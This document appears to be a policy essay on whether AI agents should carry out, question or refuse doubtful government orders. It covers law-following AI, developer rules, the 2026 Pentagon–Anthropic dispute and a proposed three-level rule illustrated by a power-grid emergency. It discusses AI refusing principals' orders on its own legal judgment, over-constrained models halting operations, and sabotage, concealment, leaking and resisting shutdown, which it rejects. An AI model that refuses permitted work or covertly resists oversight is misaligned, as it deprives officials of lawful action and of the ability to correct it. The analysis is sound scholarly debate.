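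## What do existing rules and proposals tell AI systems to do with doubtful government orders?

A president needs other people to carry out his orders. In 1952 Truman needed Sawyer to take possession of the steel mills and the companies' executives to run them, and any of them could have refused or stalled. Several legal scholars worry that AI systems will replace such people without the same readiness to refuse, and have proposed rules for what the systems should do. AI developers and the US government have also written rules. In 2026 the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic went to court after failing to agree on whose limits should apply.

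### The officials a president depends on

Rozenshtein (2025), in *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, argues that the real limits on a president's control of the government have always been practical. Nobody can supervise nearly three million employees, and career officials can stall an order, misread it or never learn what the president wants. Truman predicted that the presidency "won't be a bit like the Army" for Dwight Eisenhower, a former general, because he would give orders and nothing would happen.

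AI could remove this limit. Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts, which agencies would use to check every memo and recommendation against his preferences. The model could also produce a presidential opinion on matters he had never considered, such as a rule on wetlands permits. This would, for the first time, make workable the unitary executive theory, which holds that the president must control all executive power because the Constitution gives it to him alone. Rozenshtein also gives a real but more modest example. In early 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency used an AI model made by Meta to sort federal employees' replies to an email about leaving their jobs. He points out that the same technique would work on any email or memo.

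He also expects AI to increase the president's emergency powers. Past wars and depressions ended, but AI-enabled attacks on power grids or banks could keep the country under permanent threat, and the president's own AI systems might assess that threat. Robert Jackson warned in 1952 about an executive who decides for himself whether an emergency exists.

O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter (2026) argue in *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* that replacing government staff with obedient AI systems would remove a check on illegal orders. The law protects officials from dismissal for refusing to break it, and those who obey an illegal order may face prosecution under a later president. Officials also have their own moral and political commitments. AI systems would have none of these reasons to refuse unless the law required developers to build in something similar.

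Leaks would become rarer too. The public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Government AI systems will have to keep secrets, so officials may prefer to give them the most controversial work. AI systems could also finish a job before a court could stop it. In 1952 the steel companies were before a judge the day after the seizure, and the government could still return the mills when it lost.

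Human resistance has often failed, however, as when officials carried out the removal of Japanese Americans in 1942. Slow or reluctant staff can also obstruct a lawful policy that voters chose, and O'Keefe and colleagues accept that there are benefits when a president can carry out his program effectively. But human resistance can check a president without a court or a new statute, and if it disappears, someone will have to design a replacement.

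### Law-following AI

The most developed proposal is in *Law-Following AI* (2025), by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues. The paper proposes that AI agents in high-stakes roles, especially in government, should refuse to take illegal actions even when ordered to by their principal, the person or body they act for. It contrasts these agents with "AI henchmen", which are loyal to their principal and obey the law only to keep the principal out of trouble. A henchman would avoid a crime that the police would probably detect but commit one that served its principal and carried little risk.

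They use the example of a prison to show why this matters in government. Suppose a prisoner insults a guard, and the warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy withholds the prisoner's medicine, which permanently damages his eyesight. He can sue the warden under a federal civil rights statute, and the state will probably pay the damages. If an AI system ran the prison and did the same thing, he would have nobody to sue, because the statute applies only to a "person", the state in this example is immune, and the medical staff acted on a forged note.

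O'Keefe and colleagues would therefore require proof that an agent reliably follows the law before a government could use it in sensitive work. They considered keeping AI agents out of government but were skeptical, because citizens would lose the benefits of better administration and the government might need AI to supervise private AI systems or to keep up with other countries.

They have not settled which laws an agent should follow. They give priority to the central parts of criminal and constitutional law and to basic tort law, which covers private wrongs such as injury and fraud. They think requiring obedience to every law might be too burdensome. In 1952, an agent that followed only criminal law might well have helped with the steel seizure, while one that also followed constitutional law would have had to decide whether the president had the power to seize the mills, the question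 that went to the Supreme Court.

It is harder to say what an agent should do when the law is unsettled. It could rely on its own reading of the law, but it might reach a radically unorthodox conclusion and act on it. It could instead predict how a court would rule, which would at least tie its conclusions to those of human judges, though many legal limits on the executive never come before a court. The prediction would also need limits, so that the agent does not treat an act as lawful because it could hide the evidence, bribe a judge or get a pardon. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that an agent should have to avoid everything that might be illegal, since even conscientious people can't always tell how a law will apply. But they do not say how much legal risk is acceptable.

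The president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch, and he usually does so through the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether a statute requiring AI agents to follow the law would intrude on this authority if the agents sometimes refused to accept his interpretation, but they leave the question open. In the 2006 dispute over President Bush's surveillance program, the answer would have determined whether an agent treated the program as authorized or forbidden.

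Giving judges the last word is also risky. If one district judge could change how every government agent interpreted a law, that judge's mistakes would spread through the whole government at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that panels of judges chosen at random from around the country could hear such disputes first.

Under the law-following AI proposal, an agent's response depends only on whether the act is illegal. What Congress has done affects the answer, because an official needs authority from either a statute or the Constitution. But the proposal has no separate response for an order that is probably lawful and rests only on powers the president claims for himself. The agent goes ahead or refuses, depending on how much legal risk its designers allow.

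*Superintelligence and Law* (Kolt, 2026) describes a field called legal alignment, which covers both compliance with existing law and respect for the legal values that keep institutions legitimate. An AI system designed on this basis might have a reason to be careful about an order that bypasses Congress, even if no clear rule prohibits it.

### What developers tell their models

In January 2026, Anthropic released *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how its Claude models should behave. People who seized power illegitimately have needed many soldiers, officials and citizens to cooperate, and Anthropic, like the scholars, worries that AI could make this cooperation unnecessary. It wants Claude to refuse to help with any illegitimate attempt to seize power, even if the request comes from Anthropic.

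Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude should judge the legitimacy of a use of power by considering whether people widely recognize the process as fair, or whether it relies on fraud, coercion or evading legal and constitutional limits. Claude should also consider whether the power remains subject to real checks and whether those using it are acting openly. It must never help anyone try to seize extreme and illegitimate control over a society, its military or its economy. Anthropic also wants Claude to value checks and balances that the law does not require, because laws can change or fail to prevent abuse.

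Legislative authorization is relevant to these judgments, but Anthropic did not make it a separate test. An order to do something Congress had forbidden would look like an evasion of legal limits. An order could still fail even if a legislature had authorized the act. Germany's Enabling Act of 1933, for example, would do badly on both process and accountability.

Under Anthropic's constitution, Claude may decline openly, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. Anthropic also tells it, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorization. Claude could therefore take the place of an official who refuses an order, but not of one who leaks or quietly delays. The constitution applies to Anthropic's general-access models and does not fully fit some models the company trains for specialized uses.

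OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, which the company reorganized on 29 October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness comes first. Models should serve what people value and ordinarily treat instructions as the clearest sign of this, within limits OpenAI sets and subject to human oversight. In a 2025 edition, OpenAI told its models not to take illegal actions and ruled out uses such as mass surveillance. None of the five values depends on whether a legislature has approved an order. An official's instruction therefore starts with some weight in its favor, and the limits have to stop abusive instructions.

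In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models, which ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around a rule. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned to revise it to guide development from 2027. Putting human control first is a good defense against an AI system that goes beyond its orders, but it helps much less when the order itself is the problem, because the official who gave it may be the human in control.

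### "Any lawful use"

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the Pentagon from using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans".

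In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On 24 February he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until 27 February to accept such a term. He threatened to use the Defense Production Act if Anthropic did not agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February, according to the chronology in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

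"Any lawful use" differs from law-following AI in who decides whether a use is legal. A law-following agent has to consider for itself whether an order is legal. Under the Pentagon's term, the government promises to use the system lawfully, and its own lawyers decide what that means. The company has no contractual right to object to a use those lawyers have approved.

The term also permits a great deal when Congress has not legislated. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, blames the whole dispute on Congress's failure to set substantive rules for military AI. He thinks Anthropic would have been far more comfortable selling to the military if Congress had legislated on autonomous weapons and surveillance. As written, however, Anthropic's own terms prohibited those two uses whether or not a statute authorized them.

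### Could the government force Anthropic to change Claude?

In 1952, Truman's lawyers found the Defense Production Act's procedure for taking property too slow. Hegseth was probably threatening to use a different part of the act, Title I, which gives the president power over private contracts. Rozenshtein explains that Title I lets the president put government orders ahead of a company's other work. It also lets him require a company to accept contracts, and lets him "allocate materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defense. Administrations routinely use the power to put government orders first. They have used the power to allocate much less since the Korean War, although both the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic.

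President Biden had already applied the Act to AI, using another part of it, Title VII, to make companies report on their training runs and safety tests. This makes it harder for Anthropic to argue that the Act does not cover AI at all, but a duty to report is much milder than a duty to supply a product.

It is unclear whether the Act lets the government demand a product that a company does not make. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military's highest appeals court, notes that some agencies think it does, but he believes Congress would have needed to say so clearly. The major questions doctrine supports his view. A federal regulation also lets companies reject government orders for "an item not supplied" unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

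The strength of Hegseth's threat therefore depended on what he wanted. If he wanted the existing model without Anthropic's contractual limits, the government could argue that it was asking for the same product on different terms. The model would be identical, and the statute lets the president set conditions. Anthropic could reply that its limits are part of the service and that it doesn't offer Claude to anyone without them. Charlie Bullock, who has studied how the Act applies to AI, thinks neither argument is certain to win. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the power to allocate slightly favors the government.

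The government's case would be weaker if Hegseth wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that the model itself no longer refused, because a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government could point out that the Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology. But courts were reluctant in a similar situation in 2015 and 2016, when the FBI wanted Apple to write software to unlock iPhones. The government would have a better legal basis here, since the FBI relied on a general procedural statute. Forced retraining would also raise the question of whether the Constitution protects a company's choices about how to train a model as speech.

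Officials can remove a contractual limit on an AI system by changing the contract, but to remove a refusal built into the model, they need someone to retrain it, and the developer may be unwilling.

If Anthropic had received a formal order, Bullock expected it to comply under protest and go straight to court, since the Act makes disobedience a crime. The steel executives did the same in 1952. But even without a legal victory, a plausible threat might have been enough for Hegseth to make Anthropic accept the Pentagon's terms. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted them for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work too.

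When Hegseth made the threat, the Act's most recent extension ran only through September 2026. The government kept using the Act after that. On 8 October the Energy Department announced up to $150 million for oil refineries (*Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery*, 2026), and later that month President Trump invoked the Act again to increase oil production (Jeyaretnam, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*, 2026). This suggests that Congress had renewed the Act, but an administration's use of a statute does not prove that every part of it is still in force. The October funding came from Title III, so it is little evidence of whether the Title I powers that Hegseth had threatened to use are still in force.

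### The supply-chain designation

After Anthropic refused, Hegseth used procurement law, formally determining on 3 March 2026 that using Claude in the department's systems "presents a significant supply chain risk". Three days later the department's chief information officer ordered Claude's removal within 180 days. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that this label was hard to reconcile with the earlier threat to compel supply, which implied that the product was essential to the government.

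Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, and the company challenged the designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, finding that the administration had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its views on AI safety. Her ruling also halted two wider measures: Trump had banned Anthropic across the whole government, and Hegseth had forbidden companies that work for the military to deal with it at all.

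On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority found that the Pentagon had ample support for its view that Claude presented a risk covered by the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, and it rejected the claim of retaliation.

The Pentagon's best argument concerned reliability. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Hegseth had raised the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down and causing military operations to fail. A commander can replace an officer who refuses an order, but if every unit relies on the same model, its refusal could affect all of them at once. This is a strong reason to want to know a system's limits in advance, but a weaker reason to object to limits the Pentagon had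 read and signed, since it could have planned around them or used another supplier for the prohibited work.

Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights. On 13 October, it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argued that the ruling gave the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argued that Hegseth had not provided the notice and chance to respond that Congress required.

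That last argument, that the executive had not met the conditions of its own statute, resembles the one that succeeded in *Hamdan*. The appeals court had accepted that the secretary could exclude Anthropic immediately on urgent national security grounds. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018.

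The September ruling let the Pentagon stop using Claude. The court did not decide whether the Defense Production Act lets the government force a developer to remove a model's limits. The ruling still gives developers a reason not to impose restrictions that they expect would lose them government business.

### Memorandum 11

On 5 June 2026, between the designation and the court rulings, Trump applied a similar policy to all national security agencies. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that agency staff depend on, though it does not contain the phrase "any lawful use". Companies may not materially modify such a system without the government's knowledge and approval. As far as the law permits, agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate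 these policies.

Agency heads can grant exceptions of up to a year. They must report each exception to two of the president's assistants within 30 days, but the memorandum does not require them to tell Congress. Breaking Defense noted that such an exception could cover Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model that the National Security Agency was using.

The memorandum also requires AI systems to operate in accordance with applicable laws and bars agencies from using them for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". Commanders and agency heads are responsible for meeting these obligations. *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the privacy organization EPIC, dismissed the assurances about constitutional rights and civil liberties as lip service.

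The administration bases its case on accountability. In the memorandum, Trump describes an unbroken chain of command from the democratic process through civilian and military leaders to the people who carry out a mission. Voters can remove a president but have no say in who runs an AI company. This is a good argument against letting a developer set military policy. It is a less persuasive argument for obedience, because the memorandum defines the chain of command by its purpose of accomplishing "a lawful objective", and someone still has to notice when the objective is unlawful.

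It is unclear whether an agency could use a law-following model under this policy. Refusals that the government knew about and approved could help satisfy the requirement to operate within the law. But if the model refused an order that the agency's lawyers considered legal, the agency could accuse the developer of preventing the system's use. The policy would cause the most trouble over doubtful orders and little over plainly illegal ones, which agencies also have a duty not to give.

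### How close does anyone come to Jackson's categories?

None of these proposals, company rules or government policies makes an AI system's deference depend on Jackson's three categories. Rozenshtein mentions the steel case in his 2025 lecture, but only as an exception to the courts' habit of deferring to presidents in emergencies.

Some of the scholars consider giving Congress an earlier role. Rozenshtein suggests that Congress could require the executive to get its authorization before using highly capable AI systems, though he expects a president to veto such a law. In their 2026 essay, O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether Congress should have to approve individual systems for particular functions, and how it could prevent their use for anything else. They also ask whether developers could design government AI to obey court orders automatically or to report abuses to Congress.

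*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) comes closer on the technical side. It proposes registering each AI agent to a legally responsible person and attaching a machine-readable legal instrument to the agent. Software would check the instrument whenever the agent acted, taking account of the legislation and court decisions then in force. The paper aims to establish who is liable for what an agent does and under what authority it acts, a broader goal than protecting Congress from the president.

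Approving a system in advance is simpler than checking every order, but it would miss a case like the steel seizure. Congress might approve an AI system to manage the government's steel contracts without expecting anyone to use it to take over a mill. The system would have to compare the order with what Congress had authorized to detect the difference.

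## What would an AI system do under a three-level rule?

Comparing an order with what Congress has authorized matters only if the result changes what the AI system does. A three-level rule would set a default response for each of Jackson's categories. The rule adapts categories that Jackson meant for judges, and an AI system would have to apply it before acting.

### The rule and its limits

When an executive orders an AI system to do something, the system first works out what the legislature has done about acts of that kind. It then responds as follows:

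- If the legislature authorized the act, the system carries out the order within the limits of the statute.
- If the legislature was silent, the system does the parts of the order that are both reversible and low in stakes. For the rest, it asks the official to confirm the order and state its legal basis.
- If the legislature forbade the act, the system declines openly.

Some limits apply in every category. The system does not help kill or persecute civilians, or help an executive stop the courts, voters or legislature from overruling or removing him. These limits cover cases like the removal of Japanese Americans and the German Enabling Act, where the legislature approved the abuse. The list is short because, as Chase warned in 1866, nobody can foresee every emergency.

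If the system finds that Congress has neither authorized nor forbidden an act, the official has to name a provision and explain how it covers the act. A general appeal to the Constitution and laws, like Truman's in 1952, is not enough because it would fit almost any order. If the official names a statute that the system had overlooked, the system treats the order as authorized. If he can cite only inherent power, the system has to weigh the chance that the order is unlawful against the stakes.

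An honest official can usually answer such a question quickly, and a court can later examine the answer. The question can also expose a weak claim, as it did in the steel and tariff cases.

The three-level rule is stricter about forbidden acts than Jackson, who left a president a narrow chance of winning against a statute. Under the rule, the system declines to carry out a forbidden act until a court has upheld the president. This would sometimes be a mistake, as in the dispute over passports for Americans born in Jerusalem. An AI system that issued passports would have refused to follow the State Department's policy, and the Supreme Court later ruled for the president. That mistake would have done little harm, because a clerk could have issued the passport.

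### What open refusal includes

Declining means not taking part and immediately telling the official which instructions the system will not carry out and which law it believes forbids them. The official can then correct a mistake, give the job to someone else, or drop the plan. The system also reports truthfully what it has already done, continues its other lawful work, and accepts shutdown or replacement.

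A system that openly refuses an order does not sabotage the work, conceal what it is doing or resist shutdown. For a system that helps run a power grid, sabotage could mean sending plants the wrong output figures. Concealment could mean agreeing to the order and then working slowly, or pretending that a connection had failed. Changing passwords to keep staff out would be resisting human control. The system also does not obstruct a person who carries out the order by hand, or contact a newspaper on its own initiative. If a legislature created an official channel for reporting unlawful orders, the system could use it.

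The system gives up methods that human officials have used to good effect, such as stalling and leaking, because it will sometimes be wrong about the law. If it deceives officials whenever it believes an order is unlawful, they cannot find and correct its mistakes or trust its reports, even on lawful work.

Refusing in the middle of a task needs more care. Suppose the system is already directing several power plants when a court rules that the order was unlawful. Giving up control at once might cause a blackout, so the system should keep the plants steady, refuse to take control of any others, and hand over to the plants' staff as soon as they are ready.

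If an AI system refuses, the government can still act, because the official can telephone the plants himself. A mistaken refusal therefore does less harm, but only if the government has kept people who know how to do the work. If it has dismissed them, the system's refusal prevents it from acting. A government that adopted the rule would have to keep people who could do any task that it could not safely leave undone.

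### One order under three statutes

Suppose a severe cold wave hits the Midwest, several power plants fail and the secretary of energy declares a grid emergency. An AI agent at the Energy Department can send instructions to plants through the regional grid operator, which balances supply and demand across several states. The secretary tells the agent to take over dispatch at 40 private power plants until further notice. Dispatch means deciding which plants run, when, and at what output. Only the statute changes between versions of this example. Assume the agent classifies the order correctly in each one.

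In the **authorized** case, the law is the real one, section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, which Congress passed in 1935. The government can invoke it during a war, or when it determines that an emergency exists because of a sudden increase in demand, a shortage of electricity, generating facilities or fuel, or "other causes". It may then "require by order" temporary connections and whatever generation or delivery of electricity it judges will best meet the emergency and serve the public interest. It does not have to give notice or hold a hearing first. The statute refers to a commission, but the secretary of energy now exercises the power.

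*The President and the Power Grid*, an essay in the Michigan Law Review, traces the section to electricity shortages in the First World War. In 1935, a Senate committee called it "a temporary power". The government used it 22 times during the Second World War, mainly when defense production needed more electricity than was available. Recent orders have often been very short. During a heat wave in September 2023, the Texas grid operator asked for permission to exceed emissions limits, and the order lasted 26.5 hours. An order for Hurricane Milton in 2024 lasted three days. When Hurricane Laura struck in August 2020, the Department of Energy found an emergency in Texas because large areas would lack reliable electricity, threatening life and health.

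The cold wave closely resembles these emergencies, so the agent treats the order as authorized. It can also confirm that the statute covers the plants' owners. A department regulation in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, applies the section to any company, public agency, city or cooperative that owns or operates generating facilities. The agent accepts the secretary's figures for the shortage because Congress left that determination to him.

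But the agent still has to keep the order within the statute. The power is temporary, so the agent asks for an end date to replace "until further notice." If running the plants might break an environmental rule, the order expires after 90 days at most, and the secretary may require generation only during the hours necessary to meet the emergency. He can renew the order, but he must first consult the federal agency responsible for the affected environmental interest.

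The agent must treat the words "take over" similarly. The secretary may require a company to generate electricity, but the section does not mention taking possession of a plant or operating its equipment. The agent therefore sends each company an order that sets its hours and output, and the company's staff run the plant. If a company refuses, the agent leaves the plant's controls alone and tells the secretary, who can ask a court to enforce the order. Truman faced a similar choice in 1952 between placing compulsory orders for steel and seizing the mills.

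Payment need not delay the order. If the companies cannot agree on terms, the secretary can set their compensation after a hearing, which he may hold before or after the order takes effect.

**Silent.** Suppose that Congress has never legislated on emergency control of power plants. The real law was closer to this before 1935. *The President and the Power Grid* describes how the War Industries Board, which coordinated military purchasing in the First World War, asked Congress to let the president centralize control of the existing electricity system, but Congress did not pass the bill. A judge might treat that as a refusal, so suppose also that nobody ever introduced such a bill. The secretary relies on the president's general duty to protect the country.

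The agent forecasts the shortage, works out which plants could help, drafts a schedule and asks the owners to raise their output voluntarily. Officials can abandon these steps without having taken anything from anyone. Some owners may agree, especially if they expect payment, in which case the agent needs no power to compel them. Before it compels the others, it asks the secretary to confirm the order and name a legal basis.

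If the executive can cite only inherent power, the agent may still follow part of the order. It might control the plants for six hours to prevent a blackout that night, but refuse to control them for the rest of the winter. The stakes can depend heavily on how long an order lasts. Since May 2025, the Energy Department has used section 202(c) to keep the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan open. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Loses First Court Case Challenging DOE Orders for Coal Plants* (2026) puts the cost at $642,000 a day, based on the owner's financial filings. At that rate, a 90-day order costs about $58 million.

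Whether an instruction can be reversed also depends on the plant. An extra hour of output is easy to stop, but a plant that postpones urgent repairs to keep running may suffer lasting damage. The agent would need information about the plant's condition from the owners before deciding which instructions it could safely send.

In the last version, Congress has **forbidden** the action by providing that the government "shall have no authority to compel" generation at a private plant, even in an emergency. The wording comes from a real limit in section 202(b), which covers routine connections between utilities and denies the government any authority to make a utility enlarge its generating facilities for one.

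The agent tells the secretary that it will not send compulsory instructions and cites the prohibition. It can still forecast the shortage and ask owners for voluntary help, because Congress has forbidden only compulsion. If the secretary replies that people will freeze, the agent still declines under the rule, even if he is right. He can call the plants himself and answer for it afterwards, or ask Congress to change the law. This is the hardest case for the rule, because people could die during a delay of a few hours.

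These responses are for an agent that works for the government. If an agent works for the grid operator or a plant owner, its principal receives the order. Jones Day's *DOE Orders on Availability of Coal-Fired Power Plants Challenged in Court* (2026) notes that recent orders under section 202(c) require grid operators to "take all measures necessary" to keep certain coal units available. The company's managers then have to decide whether to refuse or to obey under protest, as the steel executives did, and their agent should leave that choice to them.

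### When is an order doubtful enough to decline?

A short calculation can show how much legal doubt should lead an agent to decline an order. Let p be the probability that the order is unlawful, L the harm from carrying out an unlawful order, and D the harm from declining a lawful one. Assume that carrying out a lawful order or declining an unlawful one does no harm.

If the agent carries out the order, its expected cost is pL. If it declines, its expected cost is (1 − p)D. Declining is better when

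pL > (1 − p)D.

Adding pD to both sides gives p(L + D) > D, so the agent should decline when

p > D / (D + L).

The right-hand side is the threshold, and it depends only on the ratio of L to D. If carrying out an unlawful order would be nine times as bad as declining a lawful one, then L = 9D and the threshold is 0.10. If declining a lawful order would be four times as bad as carrying out an unlawful one, then D = 4L and the threshold is 0.80.

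The probabilities in this table are invented for illustration:

| What Congress has done | Invented p | Response if L = 9D (threshold 0.10) | Response if D = 4L (threshold 0.80) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Authorized** the act | 0.05 | Carry out | Carry out |
| Been **silent** | 0.40 | Decline | Carry out |
| **Forbidden** the act | 0.95 | Decline | Decline |

With these numbers, the stakes change the answer only when Congress has been silent. L = 9D might describe a mild shortage in which the secretary wants control of the plants for months. D = 4L might describe a blackout expected that night and a six-hour order. This fits Jackson's expectation that events would decide such cases.

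The calculation also helps to explain why the agent should ask the secretary before it decides. If the answer would settle the legal question for certain, asking would avoid the expected loss from the better of the agent's two options, which is the smaller of pL and (1 − p)D. For a silent order with p = 0.40 and L = 9D, the expected loss is 3.6D from carrying out the order and 0.6D from declining, so asking is worthwhile if the delay does less than 0.6D of harm. An answer is worth most when p is exactly at the threshold, because the two options then have the same expected loss. In practice the secretary's answer will seldom settle the question, so asking avoids less of the loss, and a long delay is harder to justify.

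L has to include harm to everyone, not only to the agent's principal. Section 202(c) protects a company from liability under environmental law for complying with an order, and what the company has already done stays protected if a court later strikes down the order. Congress thereby made it safer for the company to obey, but the plant's neighbors still breathe the pollution. An agent that counted only its principal's legal risk would greatly underestimate L.

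The formula's main weakness is that it ignores the good an unlawful order might do. If an unlawful takeover would prevent a deadly blackout, refusing to carry it out also does harm. The agent could account for this by subtracting the benefit from L, but in a large enough disaster L would become negative and the agent would carry out any order, however unlawful.

The official who wants the order carried out will often be the one who describes the disaster. If he persuades the agent that D is 30 times L, the threshold rises to about 0.97, and the agent would carry out even the forbidden order in the table. This is a good reason not to use the formula for forbidden acts. The three-level rule fixes the response to those acts, so a more frightening description cannot change it. But the agent will then be wrong in the rare case when the description is accurate and nobody else can act in time.

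The fixed response to authorized orders can also be too permissive. If carrying out an unlawful order would be 99 times as bad as declining a lawful one, the agent should decline any order whose probability p of being unlawful exceeds 0.01. An authorized order with p = 0.05 would then be too risky, but the rule would still have the agent comply unless the order crossed one of the limits that apply in every category. A designer could reduce this risk by requiring confirmation for authorized orders that cannot be undone, but the agent would then interrupt more lawful work.

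### Three other rules for the same order

Under other rules, the agent could instead follow the executive's own view of the law, refuse the secretary's order only if it is clearly illegal, or judge whether the order is legitimate overall.

| Rule | Authorized | Silent | Forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Three-level rule** | Sends orders within the statute's limits | Prepares, asks, then weighs the stakes | Declines openly |
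| **Obey the executive's legal view** | Carries out the order | Carries it out if government lawyers approve | Carries it out if government lawyers approve |
| **Refuse only clear illegality** | Carries out the order | Carries out the order | Declines if the prohibition is plain |
| **Judge overall legitimacy** | Usually carries it out, but examines its purpose | Depends on consent, openness and outside checks | Usually declines |

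**Obeying the executive's legal view** is the fastest of these rules and the most uniform, since every agent would follow the same interpretation. It leaves that interpretation to the department's lawyers, who know the statute and its history and answer to an elected president. If the agent has misread the law during a real blackout, this rule prevents a disastrous refusal. In the authorized version of the example, an agent that obeyed the lawyers would probably do as well as one that followed the three-level rule.

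The Campbell plant shows what can go wrong. The plant was more than 60 years old, and its owner, Consumers Energy, had planned for years to close it in May 2025. State and federal regulators had found that the region did not need it. About a week before the closing date, the Department of Energy ordered the plant to stay open. According to *The President and the Power Grid*, this was the first time the department had used section 202(c) without a request from a utility, a state or a grid operator. The department's *Order Addressing Arguments Raised on Rehearing* (2026) repeated the secretary's finding in an August 2025 order that parts of the Midwest faced an emergency because of shortages of electricity and generating facilities. The department's lawyers argued in court that judges owed such decisions broad deference.

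On 11 September 2026 a federal appeals court unanimously ruled that the department had exceeded its authority. Judge Cornelia Pillard called the emergency power "a narrow, last-resort backstop" (Associated Press, *Federal court rejects Trump order keeping Michigan coal plant open*, 2026). She wrote that it applied only when the department, rather than the states responsible for long-term supply, needed to act immediately. The court warned that the department's reading "invites frequent federal interventions that are unsupported by the statute" (Howland, *Court rejects DOE 'emergency' order delaying coal plant retirement as overstep*, 2026).

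Within hours, Energy Secretary Chris Wright announced another emergency order, for a coal plant in Washington state. *Over court objections, DOE issues 7th order to keep Michigan coal plant* (Walton, 2026) reported that the department issued a seventh order for the Campbell plant on 13 November. By then the owner had spent more than $300 million to keep it open. An agent that obeyed the department's legal view would have helped with all seven orders, including the one issued after the ruling.

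The department may not be defying the court, because the ruling struck down an earlier order and each new order contains a new finding of an emergency. The ruling also may not be final, since a group of states led by West Virginia has asked the full appeals court to reconsider it, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Revisit DOE Coal Plant Order Ruling*. If the full court sides with the department, an agent that obeyed the department will have avoided some unnecessary refusals.

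The three-level rule would have made less difference in May 2025 than the department's critics might hope. The first order cited a real statute and included the finding it required. An agent might have asked why nobody had requested help and why a plant with a planned closing date was suddenly essential. If the secretary had repeated that the region faced a shortage, the agent would probably have carried out the order. By November 2026, the agent would also have had the court's interpretation, and it could not have treated the seventh order as authorized without evidence of an immediate need.

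**Refusing only clearly illegal orders** resembles the duty of soldiers. A Lawfare article on AI henchmen cites Justice Sonia Sotomayor's hypothetical of a president who orders commandos to assassinate a political rival. Even if the president were immune from prosecution, soldiers would have a legal duty to refuse. An AI agent with a similar duty would refuse a few outrageous orders and otherwise leave legal questions to lawyers and courts.

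This rule works better than the three-level rule when time is short and the law is uncertain. In the version of the example where the law is silent, the agent would send the instructions immediately, which is right if a blackout is hours away. Officials could also predict the agent's refusals more easily, because it would refuse only when almost any lawyer would agree with it. The agent would have little chance to impose an unusual theory of presidential power on the government.

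But a fixed standard of clear illegality doesn't vary with the stakes. Suppose "clear" means a probability of at least 0.90. The threshold formula gives 0.90 only when D = 9L, so the rule is correct only if refusing a lawful order is always nine times as bad as carrying out an unlawful one. That ratio may be right for a six-hour order during a blackout, but it is probably wrong for a takeover that lasts months. With the invented figures for a silent order and L = 9D, the agent would carry out the order at an expected harm of 3.6D, although declining would have an expected harm of only 0.6D.

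The rule would also miss many implied prohibitions, such as the one Jackson found in the steel case. An agent that refused only clearly illegal orders would almost certainly have helped seize the mills.

**Judging overall legitimacy** means weighing process, openness and accountability, as in Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. This works better than the three-level rule when an official abuses a valid power. Suppose section 202(c) applies and the shortage is real, but the secretary chooses the plants so that most of the extra cost falls on states that voted against the president. The statute gives him wide discretion, and higher electricity bills may not amount to persecution. An agent following the three-level rule might comply, while one that judged legitimacy could object to his purpose.

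Judging legitimacy could also help the agent in the silent category. If the states, the grid operator and most of the owners wanted the secretary to coordinate the plants, the agent would have a good reason to help even though Congress had said nothing. If they all objected and he refused to publish the order, it would have a good reason to decline. The three-level rule gives the agent no way to weigh this evidence unless the evidence affects the legality of the order or the estimates of L and D.

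The agent would be making a political judgment with few fixed limits. Two models could disagree about whether the secretary was favoring his allies or choosing the cheapest plants. Officials could not easily predict the result, and they could try to change it by describing the same order in more appealing terms. The secretary could answer a refusal from the three-level agent by citing section 202(c), but citing a statute would not resolve this agent's refusal, because it might accept that the order was lawful and still consider it illegitimate.

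## Who would classify the order, and how reliably?

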